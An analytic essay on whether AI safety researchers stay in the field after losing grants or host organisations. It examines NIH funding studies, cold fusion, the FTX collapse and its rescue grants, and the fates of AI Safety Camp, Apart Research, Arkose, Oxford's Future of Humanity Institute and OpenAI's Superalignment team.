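Under the institutional explanation, a researcher who loses one funder may change agenda to please another. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH calls for proposals on particular topics to estimate how much money such a change takes. Myers explains in an appendix that reviewers judge these proposals in groups defined by scientific subject, but the proposals compete for money within institutes defined by disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of success if one institute has less to spend that year.

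The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which Myers called a small difference in practice, would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure but also concludes that even a marginal change of topic takes a substantial amount of money.

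The change didn't last, either. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019), a summary for a general audience, Myers reports that winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

If safety researchers are similar, a funder can more easily pay them to work on a topic for a while than change their interests. The comparison is loose, though. Myers studied scientists deciding whether to pursue extra money, and someone whose only grant has just ended might change subject for much less money. Biomedical scientists may also have animals, equipment and years of training tied to one problem. Moving from one set of experiments on language models to another is probably easier.

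### Cold fusion after 1989

None of these studies covers people who lost their funding and their scientific standing together and carried on. Cold fusion does, although it is only a case history. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had fused atomic nuclei in a jar of water, which normally takes the heat of a hydrogen bomb. According to an essay from Caltech, the affair was over for mainstream science about five weeks later, when researchers from that university took the claim apart at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May. No replication ever satisfied the critics, as Kruglinski (2006) reports in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*

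Work on cold fusion went on anyway. According to a review by Britz, the main point of the sociologist Bart Simon's book *Undead Science* is that cold fusion survived in a parallel community. Some members diverted money from other grants, while others were amateurs or retired researchers working at home. Seventeen years after the announcement, a physicist at MIT told Kruglinski that there were about 20 basic experiments of interest. ASME's *Cold Fusion 25 Years Later* found the subject still active on the fringe, as research on "low-energy nuclear reactions".

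A line of research can outlive its funding and reputation by decades. The researchers in this case lived on pensions or on grants meant for other work, which suggests that belief keeps people working only when they have money from somewhere. Published accounts are about the scientists who continued, and there is no count of how many tried the experiment in 1989 and gave it up. If a thousand gave up and thirty continued, the case shows that almost everyone left and a few persisted.

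Cold fusion also complicates the predictions about failed methods, because the researchers who remained did not accept that their method had failed. They still had their experiments, their belief and one another, and any of the three could explain their persistence equally well. Testing these predictions in AI safety would require researchers who agree that their method didn't work.

### What to expect in AI safety

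The studies of money suggest that losing a grant reduces the number of people who stay, and that the size of the effect depends on what other jobs and funding are available. Where other labs are hiring, a temporary funding gap lowers the share who stay by a few percentage points. Where there is almost no other money, losing a year's salary might lower it by tens of points. AI safety has usually been closer to the American case, with several donors funding research and both non-profits and large companies employing researchers.

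This weakens the earlier invented example of ten researchers who lost their funding. The example assumed that each researcher would have a 0.5 chance of staying if the institutional explanation were true. That might suit a Soviet institute in 1993, but 0.75 seems fairer for researchers who can apply elsewhere. At 0.75, eight of the ten staying is almost no evidence against the institutional explanation (a likelihood ratio of about 1.07).

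Detecting small effects also requires large samples. If 80% of a comparison group stays in the field, a study would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a 6-point drop, it would need about 770 per group. A fall from 90% to 50% would take only about 20 per group to detect. No single event in AI safety is likely to affect thousands of people, so a study of one could detect a very large drop but would probably miss an effect the size of the NIH's. Finding no significant drop would not show that money is unimportant.

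Ordinary turnover can also mislead. The share of NIH-funded staff at universities fell by about 30 points in five years even when their grants arrived on time, so the departure of a third of a failed funder's grantees would be weak evidence that losing the funding made them leave. A research agenda that still produces papers may be doing so with new people, as happened in the subfields that lost a star scientist.

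AI safety is younger than these sciences, and few of its researchers are likely to have the secure contracts that protected NIH-funded faculty, so the 6.1-point effect on students and postdocs is probably a better guide than the 3-point average. The field is also small, which makes comparison groups hard to find. Azoulay and colleagues could choose from tens of thousands of subfields, but AI safety has few agendas, and many of the people working on them know one another.

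Demand from industry is a bigger difference. Staff whose NIH funding was interrupted were no more likely to move into industry than their uninterrupted peers. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than those peers and were more likely to take a new university job. Someone who can run experiments on language models has better options, including a company's safety team or a job making models more capable. After losing a grant, many AI safety researchers could therefore change jobs but stay in the field, or far more could leave it than the biomedical figures suggest. Job titles alone may not show which has happened.

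The biomedical labs also had no organised social movement around them. A technician whose salary stopped could turn to family and colleagues, but not to a network of people who thought her work might prevent a catastrophe. Help from such a network should make AI safety researchers more likely to stay than the NIH figures imply, though it is less dependable when their donors and friends belong to the same circle.

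## The FTX collapse, which hit funding and identity together

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and AI safety researchers lost grants it had promised them. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also effective altruism's most famous donor, and US prosecutors soon accused him of stealing billions of dollars from customers. Many researchers lost a funder in the same week that the scandal damaged their community's reputation. The bankruptcy is perhaps the field's closest thing to an as-if random loss of money, but so much else changed that winter that the effect of losing the money is hard to isolate.

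### What FTX paid for

Most of FTX's AI safety grants came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm that launched in February 2022. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September it had committed more than $160 million. AI accounted for 76 of the 262 but only $20 million of the $132 million. The largest category by value was effective altruism, at $34 million. The fund awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its student groups, and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The fund's failure could therefore weaken community ties even without a scandal, by leaving less money for the places where members meet.

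The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend largely as they saw fit. Many AI grants were small and came through these regrantors. By mid-June they had made 60 AI grants worth $11 million, some of which paid one person for three or six months of research. Independent researchers have no employer to cover a missing payment, and *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an essay by someone who received a regrant in another area, mentions "many independent AI safety researchers" among the beneficiaries.

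Press reports gave much larger totals. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. But FTX spent $500 million of that on shares in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic kept the original money. The Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, which is a better measure of what the field stood to lose.

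### Unpaid grants and the threat of repayment

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (quoted in Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Grantees who were still waiting for their money were hit hardest. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a PhD at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked the university to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

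People who had already been paid faced a different problem, because the FTX estate might reclaim the money. US bankruptcy law makes it relatively easy to recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, here after about 13 August 2022. Earlier payments were safer, though the regrant recipient behind the essay was paid before that window and still waited for the estate to ask for the money back. By April 2023 a bankruptcy lawyer had heard from about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million. Howcroft reports that none of those the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand. At that stage, these grantees' main loss was the confidence to spend their grants.

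Some organisations chose to return their FTX money. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called the decision straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. The center is therefore a poor example of an organisation surviving the loss of its funder. If the groups most willing to return money are the ones that can best afford to, counting them among the victims will make the loss look less harmful than it was.

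### The rescue

Other donors stepped in quickly. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruist community. Grantees could apply if FTX had never paid them or if they wanted to set its money aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the benefits of stability, but it was raising its standards and expected to turn down some applicants, possibly "a sizeable fraction".

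Ajeya Cotra had begun making grants at Open Philanthropy only in October, but she was soon working full-time on what its *New roles on my team* calls "bailout grants", until about late January 2023. One of the rescue grants gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also recorded $753,162 for individual grantees' "career transition plans". This figure understates the rescue because grants to organisations are listed separately. It is also weak evidence of retention, since a career transition could mean a move from independent research to a safety team, or out of the field altogether.

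Smaller offers came from within the community. Nonlinear, a non-profit that had won a Future Fund grant, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to people in immediate difficulty. The money came from its staff and from effective altruists who take well-paid jobs to donate. Someone set up a job-matching service for stranded grantees. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, also had a fellowship open to PhD students in AI safety, and the deadline happened to be a few days away, on 15 November.

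Because of this help, the collapse is weak evidence against the institutional explanation. A grantee whom Open Philanthropy rescued in January was in much the same position as the biomedical staff whose NIH money arrived late, and retention among those staff fell by only a few points. The help also came largely through community ties, so a researcher who got through the winter on an effective altruist's savings is evidence both that identity mattered and that she needed money.

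### How far the scandal loosened community ties

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had won $700,000 from the Future Fund, surveyed effective altruists after the collapse. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. About 38% said they were now less likely to associate with effective altruism in public, and 31% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Only 25% said the collapse had given them concerns about its principles.

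The scandal probably weakened ties less among AI safety researchers than among other members of the movement. Rethink Priorities found that people who prioritised longtermist causes, which concern the long-run future and include AI risk, were less worried on every question about the movement, its leaders and its ideas. People who favoured global poverty and mental health were more worried.

A second survey, from December 2023 to January 2024, had 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. This is a small change, and FTX may not be the main reason for it. Of the 304 people who explained any dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the way the movement ranks causes and 20% named its leadership. Recalled satisfaction is also unreliable. People who had answered in 2022 recalled their satisfaction after the collapse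 as about 6.9, but they had reported 7.4 at the time. The half-point fall in the first survey relied on memory too, although satisfaction also fell among people who answered later in 2022.

Changes in behaviour are more relevant to cohesion. In the second survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects. Far fewer had left its online spaces (6.8%), stopped attending its events (5.5%) or stopped working on any of its projects (4.3%, or about 17 people). Most of those who dropped the name seem to have kept everything else, so their responses provide little test of the identity-based explanation.

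The 4.3% figure is probably too low, because people who had left the movement were unlikely to answer a survey about it. If they were half as likely to answer as those who stayed, the true share would be about 8%. If they were a tenth as likely, it would be about 31%. Even a perfect figure would not measure retention in AI safety. Someone who moved from an effective altruist charity to a technology company's safety team might say she had stopped working on the movement's projects, and she would still be in the field. (Some people did break with the community and carry on with safety research.)

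### What became of the grantees

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the Future Fund's AI grantees were still in the field a year later. The few available cases suggest different answers. Goldstein's research received new money. The Alignment Research Center had other backers. Apart Research, which received $95,000 in 2022 to set up as a safety organisation, was still on a list of active ones in 2025. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had received $290,000 towards its directors' salaries and its events.

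Kettnaker is the only grantee whom Howcroft names as having left a PhD. The order of events is clear and he looked for other funding before he left, so his case is good evidence about how money keeps people in their positions. It says less about AI safety, because he was studying the philosophy of computer science and may never have counted as a safety researcher. Other grants on the published list would be more useful to follow up, such as $50,000 for one person's six months of AI safety research and $100,000 for research assistants to help a PhD student at Columbia. But public lists of awards don't show which of these the fund had paid by November, and without that information researchers can't tell who lost anything.

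The whole field nearly tripled in size in the three years after FTX failed, according to one author's estimates. A widely read estimate for 2022 was about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one), 300 of them technical. The same author's September 2025 update gave a total of about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

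Part of that increase comes from better counting. The update covers more organisations than the original. Its fitted growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical staff would imply roughly 230 such staff in 2022 instead of 100. The author used team pages, LinkedIn and published research to make an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers who knew the field disputed some of the guesses, including those for the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

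The method has two worse faults for studying FTX. The update assumes that each organisation has had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025, so a group that lost half its staff in 2023 and later replaced them would show no dip. The estimate also counts people by organisation, so it probably misses most independent researchers, who depended on regrants.

A dip would be hard to see even in accurate annual figures. If the collapse drove out 30 of 300 technical researchers, newcomers would replace them in about six months, since the fitted growth rate of 21% a year adds about 63 people annually to a group that size. The annual total would still rise, even though a tenth of the original researchers had left.

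### ChatGPT and the return of money

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy. To the public, students and donors, the release made powerful AI seem much closer. In Open Philanthropy's appeal for new staff in October 2023, Cotra described a recent boom in interest in AI and large numbers of technical people newly drawn to safety.

The boom could have kept grantees in the field by creating jobs, making the danger more believable and giving researchers better models to experiment on. It also raised the pay of anyone who could build such systems, which would have drawn some people away, but the growth in headcount suggests that the effects keeping people in the field were stronger. Exact dates don't help much to separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of FTX. Kettnaker took almost twelve weeks to leave after the bankruptcy, so most of the departures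 that FTX caused would have come when ChatGPT was already out.

Funding was also changing for other reasons. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced a temporary pause on most new longtermist grants. When it lifted the pause, it adopted a stricter standard, which only about 55% of its longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months, by value, would have met. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* attributes the change partly to FTX and partly to other causes, including a fall in Meta's share price.

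FTX's grantees and Open Philanthropy's had therefore both lost something. If retention fell in both groups, a study comparing them would understate how much money matters.

The shortage didn't last, at least for technical research. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023, well above the annual totals of the several years before. The figure was $40 million in 2024 and on course to exceed $130 million in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy (2025). The field kept growing after the collapse, but the largest remaining donor roughly quintupled its technical grants during that growth, as the institutional explanation would predict, and most members who answered the surveys had kept their ties. The growth therefore doesn't show that the field depends little on money or on the good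 name of effective altruism.

### Comparisons that could still work

Almost everyone in the community lived through both the scandal and the arrival of ChatGPT, so researchers can hold those events roughly constant by comparing people who lost different amounts of money.

The simplest test would compare grantees whom FTX had already paid with those still waiting. The same funder had chosen both groups, and both were caught in the same scandal. But payment dates were not random, since large or multi-year grants may have arrived later or in instalments, and universities may take longer than individuals to process a payment.

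The 90-day rule allows something closer to a regression discontinuity. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone could have known that a payment on 20 August would be easier to claw back than one on 5 August. Researchers paid on either side of the cutoff should be alike, except that those paid later had more reason to fear a demand for repayment. Payment dates are available for at least some grantees. A complaint the estate later filed against one of them gives the dates of six transfers between March and October. But such a study would measure the effect of legal worry, which is probably much smaller than the effect of losing a salary.

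Rejected applicants are another possible comparison group. The Future Fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants, 15 of them for AI. Researchers could track near misses and narrow winners from the summer of 2022 onward and compare them using a difference-in-differences analysis. But there is no public sign that the fund used a numerical cutoff, and 15 grants are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Some rejected applicants would also have found other funding by November, which FTX's failure would not have affected. Before the collapse, a reader of the fund's first progress report suggested following up with rejected applicants to measure what the fund's grants achieved.

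Open Philanthropy may hold better data. To set its new standard, it ranked nearly all its own longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with a number made by FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. It decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions. A researcher with access to the ranking could compare former FTX grantees in the fourth and fifth tiers. Both groups had lost the same donor and faced the same scandal, but those in the fourth tier should have had a better chance of new money. Open Philanthropy called the ranking "very messy", and its staff made some rescue decisions before finishing it. A grantee's tier would therefore predict only loosely whether they got money, and the study would need many more people to compensate.

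Comparing the fund's AI grantees with those in its other causes would give a rough idea of how much the AI boom offset the harm from the collapse, but not of how severe that harm was. The fund had made 30 grants for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes by June 2022. Institutions outside AI also gave up FTX money. Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford planned to return gifts it had received largely for pandemic research, which totaled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit. If, to use invented figures, 80% of the AI grantees and 65% of the biosecurity grantees were still in their fields a year later, the 15-point gap would mostly reflect differences between the fields, such as the excitement over ChatGPT and fading interest in pandemics as Covid receded, because both groups had lost the same donor and Open Philanthropy's rescue was open to both.

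None of these designs isolates the effect of identity. To do that, a study would have to compare safety researchers inside and outside the effective altruist community whose salaries never depended on FTX or on effective altruist donors. The scandal should have affected the members more, but the two groups probably already differed in other ways, including how worried they were about AI.

No one seems to have made any of these comparisons, and small samples would limit all of them. Even if each of the 76 AI grants had gone to a different person, and FTX had paid exactly half of the grants, a comparison of the two halves could reliably detect only a fall in retention of about 30 percentage points or more. The real groups would be smaller, since some grants went to organisations and prize competitions.

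## Groups that lost their grants or their host organisation

The institutional explanation covers two kinds of support, grants and organisations, and researchers can lose one without the other. Grants pay their salaries. Organisations employ them, hold the grants, provide desks and computing power, and keep colleagues together. Many FTX grantees lost their funding but worked alone, without a host organisation. Other AI safety groups kept their organisation while its money ran out, or lost it while donors were still willing to pay.

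If only money matters, we would expect researchers whose host closes while funding is still available to carry on elsewhere with little trouble. If the organisation matters too, we would expect some to leave the field, or stop working together, even though they could still be paid. When the money goes but the organisation remains, the useful evidence is how long people keep working and what they live on.

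### AI Safety Camp's unpaid edition

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme that puts newcomers into small teams for a three-month research project. Some of its grants had come from FTX, and after FTX went bankrupt the camp's organisers froze $255,000 in case the estate demanded the money back. That was roughly the camp's whole payroll for a year, which came to $252,000 for three organisers at $7,000 a month each. Early in 2023 the organisers asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, and it declined.

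That June the camp froze a year's salary for its three staff, and the operations coordinator left. The other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, decided to run one more edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from another donor, but could spend it only on participants' stipends. The edition, which ended in spring 2024, had the camp's smallest staff and 159 participants, which Linsefors reported was the most the camp had ever had.

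While AI Safety Camp was still running, its organisers announced that they had "no personal runway left to do this again", meaning no more savings to live on, and that they would not run a tenth edition without funding. A public appeal then raised just enough to pay both organisers for another edition.

The camp has depended on such appeals ever since. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $40,000 to run the next edition. With some leftover funds, this would pay him and a fellow organiser, Robert Kralisch, $30,500 each, a little over four months' pay at the old rate, for a job that runs from August to April each year. Donors gave $45,115. By 2026 the camp had run eleven editions and was raising money for a twelfth.

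Of the three people on the payroll in June 2023, Ellen was still organising the camp in 2026. What the coordinator did next is unclear. Linsefors organised two more editions and then stopped, and AI Safety Camp reports that she has moved back to research. One donor wondered whether a lack of funds was driving organisers away, which in turn made funders hold back. Linsefors replied that she was tired of organising and that she usually lost interest after running the same event a few times. There is no reason to doubt this, but running a camp for 159 people with one colleague and no salary would also tire most people.

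The unpaid edition is some of the best evidence in AI safety that people will keep working when their pay stops. It also suggests a limit, since both organisers said they could work unpaid only once. A six-month follow-up would have found two of the three still working and missed the approaching deadline. Most of the harm from late grants in American biomedicine came early, but savings can delay a departure until long after funding stops.

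Ellen also led a research project that won $305,000 in grants, so may have had some research income while working for the camp without a salary. Calling the work "unpaid" may therefore overstate the hardship.

FTX's failure had nothing to do with the camp's quality, but the later shortages are harder to interpret. A commenter on the 2024 appeal thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining, pointing out that MATS had become more prestigious and that recent camps had produced few papers. Former participants disagreed. One had given €5,000 because he thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp. By then he worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, so a salary from one institution was helping to fund another.

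### Apart Research and Arkose

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions and trains the most promising entrants to write papers. In 2025 it appealed for $954,800 to cover the next twelve months, including $691,200 for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months, and that money would run out in June. A quarter of the target would keep its research and events going for three months. With only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

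Part of the cause was outside Apart's control. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, was short of money and turned down an application that Apart had been confident would succeed. Apart says that the fund's evaluator rated the application second among those they were handling, but that the fund couldn't afford a grant that large. Apart also admitted that it had mistakenly expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing as it had since 2022.

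By November 2025 Apart Research had about four full-time staff. It had run five competitions since June, the largest with over 1,000 participants, and was still training researchers. The eight posts were budgeted for the coming year and some may never have been filled, so half the team did not necessarily leave. Apart does not seem to have published a list of who left or where they went.

Its leaders are easier to follow. During the appeal, Apart Research said that its co-founder, Esben Kran, had become chairman and was interim chief executive until the board found a replacement. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit company working on security for advanced AI. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* identifies Raldua Veuthey as chief executive by 2026. He had been a research engineer on the team during the appeal.

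Before it closed, Arkose offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals who might move into safety research. It held 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025. About half the participants gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement. Over its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work. It reported that it received little feedback from them, often none, and that it chose to close rather than "massively change" its work to appeal to funders.

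The organisers of AI Safety Camp also refused to adapt. They had heard that another group had adopted research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and they said they were not prepared to do the same. Both refusals fit the evidence from biomedicine that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change subject. But groups that adapted successfully had no reason to publish a desperate appeal, so these cases probably make funders look less influential than they are.

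Arkose's staff provide very little evidence about retention. Its founder, Vael Gates, had already left to become head of community at FAR AI, another safety organisation. Arkose announced that move in 2024, so it was not a response to the closure. Victoria Brook took over as director, and her personal website still says she runs Arkose. A study that relies on personal websites should treat her as missing data, because people often forget to update their websites after losing a job, and counting them all as retained would make retention look too high.

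The camp and Apart may have lasted when Arkose closed because they could shrink. The camp could go without stipends and a third organiser, whereas Arkose mainly offered its staff's time. The camp also had hundreds of former participants, some of whom now had jobs in the field and were grateful enough to donate. Most people who had calls with Arkose were established professionals who had spent about an hour with it. If that difference mattered, community ties of a kind replaced some of the camp's lost grants, and the camp's survival is evidence that such ties matter as well as money.

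### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. It was among the first places to employ people to work on AI safety. In its last years it had donors but was losing its place at Oxford.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers. Much of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little capacity to process new hires and froze both hiring and fundraising from 2020. For example, Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a donor offered to pay for the expansion of a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, but getting the money through the university proved too difficult,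 so the project never expanded.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. By June 2022 that number had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

An administrative closure is closer to an as-if random loss than a donor's refusal is, because a donor who rejects a safety group has usually judged its work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. A philosophy faculty's ability to administer an institute has little to do with whether an AI researcher will still be in the field two years later. The freeze also applied to the whole institute, so it did not single out the people with the poorest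 prospects.

The disputes over management weaken this argument. Ough says the institute had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments, and they once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research before relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in those relations. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional body in the same faculty, outlived FHI, which suggests that FHI's own conduct contributed to its closure.

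If poor management both annoyed Oxford and drove researchers away, some of those researchers would have left even without the freeze. The faculty may also have been judging the work itself. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

The FTX scandal also embarrassed FHI, which by then shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, along with the rest of effective altruism. In January 2023 an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him until August, and he could not contact his colleagues during that time. It later told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, but the email could still have encouraged people to leave. At a farewell gathering, the philosopher Toby Ord called the closure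 "overdetermined".

The decline also took more than three years, from the start of the freeze to the closure, so staff could see trouble coming and look for other jobs. Anyone comparing the months before and after April 2024 would miss most of the departures.

### Where FHI's researchers went

To measure retention, someone has to fix a list of people and then find them all. A short list that can be completed consists of Bostrom and the four researchers whose later work Ough describes in his closing account of the staff:

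- Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI.
- Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy.
- Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, elsewhere in the university, to work on AI governance.
- Anders Sandberg joined a new centre for research on the long-run future and was finishing a book about what advanced civilisations could achieve.
- Nick Bostrom published a book about a world in which the development of superintelligent AI has gone well.

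Armstrong, Drexler and Ord were clearly still in AI safety. Bostrom's book is more about the benefits of AI than its dangers, so whether he counts depends on how AI safety is defined. Sandberg's new subject is outside AI safety, but he had worked on much the same questions at FHI, so his move doesn't really count as leaving the field. None of the five had abandoned the subject he worked on before.

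These five are also the people most likely to stay, because they had long careers in the subject and were well known. If all five were among the 40 or so staff at the peak, and only Armstrong, Drexler and Ord count as retained, the institute's overall retention could be anywhere from 8% (if the other 35 or so all left the field) to 95% (if they all stayed). Many of those others worked on biosecurity or administration, so anyone studying this properly would also need to decide which staff had been safety researchers.

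A fairer list would contain people who weren't chosen for their later success. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of six such people, all named, at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018. Two are easy to trace. Ben Garfinkel went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Tracing the other four would take an afternoon, and their careers would be better evidence than another famous philosopher's. However, six people is a very small sample, and some of them may have been visitors.

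Even a complete list of former staff would be hard to interpret, because ordinary turnover at FHI was high. Researchers usually had contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. If all 40 staff at the peak had been on their first contract, about 28 would have left within three years even without the freeze. FHI would normally have replaced them. The freeze could shrink the institute just by preventing this, so the fall in headcount is a poor measure of how many people lost a job they would otherwise have kept.

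Sandberg thinks FHI's short contracts selected for people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. If he is right, its long-serving researchers were unusually likely to continue their work after it closed, and generalising from them would overestimate how persistent other safety researchers are.

The governance team, by then FHI's largest group, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The group and its agenda both survived. The rest of FHI also discussed leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or transferring to the physics faculty, but staff valued the university's name, and none of the plans worked. Both parts of FHI had the same director and faculty, and donors were willing to support both, but only the part that moved to a new legal entity in time stayed together.

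This is evidence that an organisation matters separately from money, mainly because it keeps colleagues together. It is not conclusive, because the governance team chose to leave, and a large team with confident leaders and a fashionable subject might have thrived anywhere.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

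The resignations came before the closure and helped cause it, so this is a poor natural experiment and can't show what happens to researchers when an outside event takes away their team. It does show where people go when they leave a well-paid safety job while several companies want to hire them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, spoke to Fortune that August. He estimated that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and that only about 16 remained. This loss of about 47% happened within months, much faster than ordinary turnover in the biomedical labs.

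The estimate comes from one former employee who had lost confidence in the company, and it depends on whose work he regarded as AGI safety. It also measures departures from OpenAI, not from the field. Following five of the best-known people who left that year gives a mixed picture:

| | After leaving OpenAI | In AI safety a year after the team closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic about two weeks later to lead similar research | Yes |
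| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founded a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence | Depends on the boundary |
| John Schulman | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment, then left after about six months for a general AI start-up | Probably not |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Started an investment firm that bets on the growth of AI | No |

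Retention in this group is therefore two or three out of five. At the end of 2024, when Schulman was still at Anthropic, it was three or four. The group is also unusual, because OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner a month before it closed the team, so he did not choose to leave, and few researchers could raise the money for an investment firm or a new AI company. Several less prominent colleagues followed Leike to Anthropic, so retention among all 14 may well have been higher.

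Kokotajlo's departure is the most informative case about the role of money. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to former employees' shares. A salary or a shareholding cannot explain his decision, and he went on to work on the same danger for a non-profit. Conviction explains it better than the other accounts do, though he is only one person and an unusually determined one.

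In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which had about seven members. The team's job was to explain the company's mission to its own staff and to the public, so it may never have been part of AI safety, narrowly defined. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the other members moved to different jobs in the company, so they all kept their salaries. Whether that counts as retention depends on what they now work on, since a safety researcher who moves to a product team has left the field even if they stay at the same company.

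### Whether a new employer counts against the institutional explanation

The same loss can leave people, groups and agendas in very different condition:

| | People | Group | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Two of three known to have stayed in the field | Continued with one of the original three | Continued |
| Apart Research | Two leaders stayed in or near the field, the rest mostly unknown | Continued with about four staff | Continued |
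| Arkose | Last director's next job unknown | Ended | No clear successor |
| FHI | At least three of five prominent researchers stayed | Scattered, except the governance team | Continued elsewhere |
| Superalignment | Two or three of five prominent leavers stayed | Split between companies | Continued at Anthropic and partly at OpenAI |
| Mission alignment | All kept jobs at OpenAI, though perhaps not in safety | Ended | Unclear |

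The agendas survived better than the groups because research on superintelligence, AI governance and the supervision of very capable models had already spread beyond the organisations that lost it. This fits the method-based explanation, but also the institutional one, because other employers were paying for the same work.

A defender of the institutional explanation can make a similar point about the people, since Leike and Ord both moved from one institution to another. If safety researchers always find a new employer, the fact that they stay in the field after a closure seems to support the idea that jobs keep them there.

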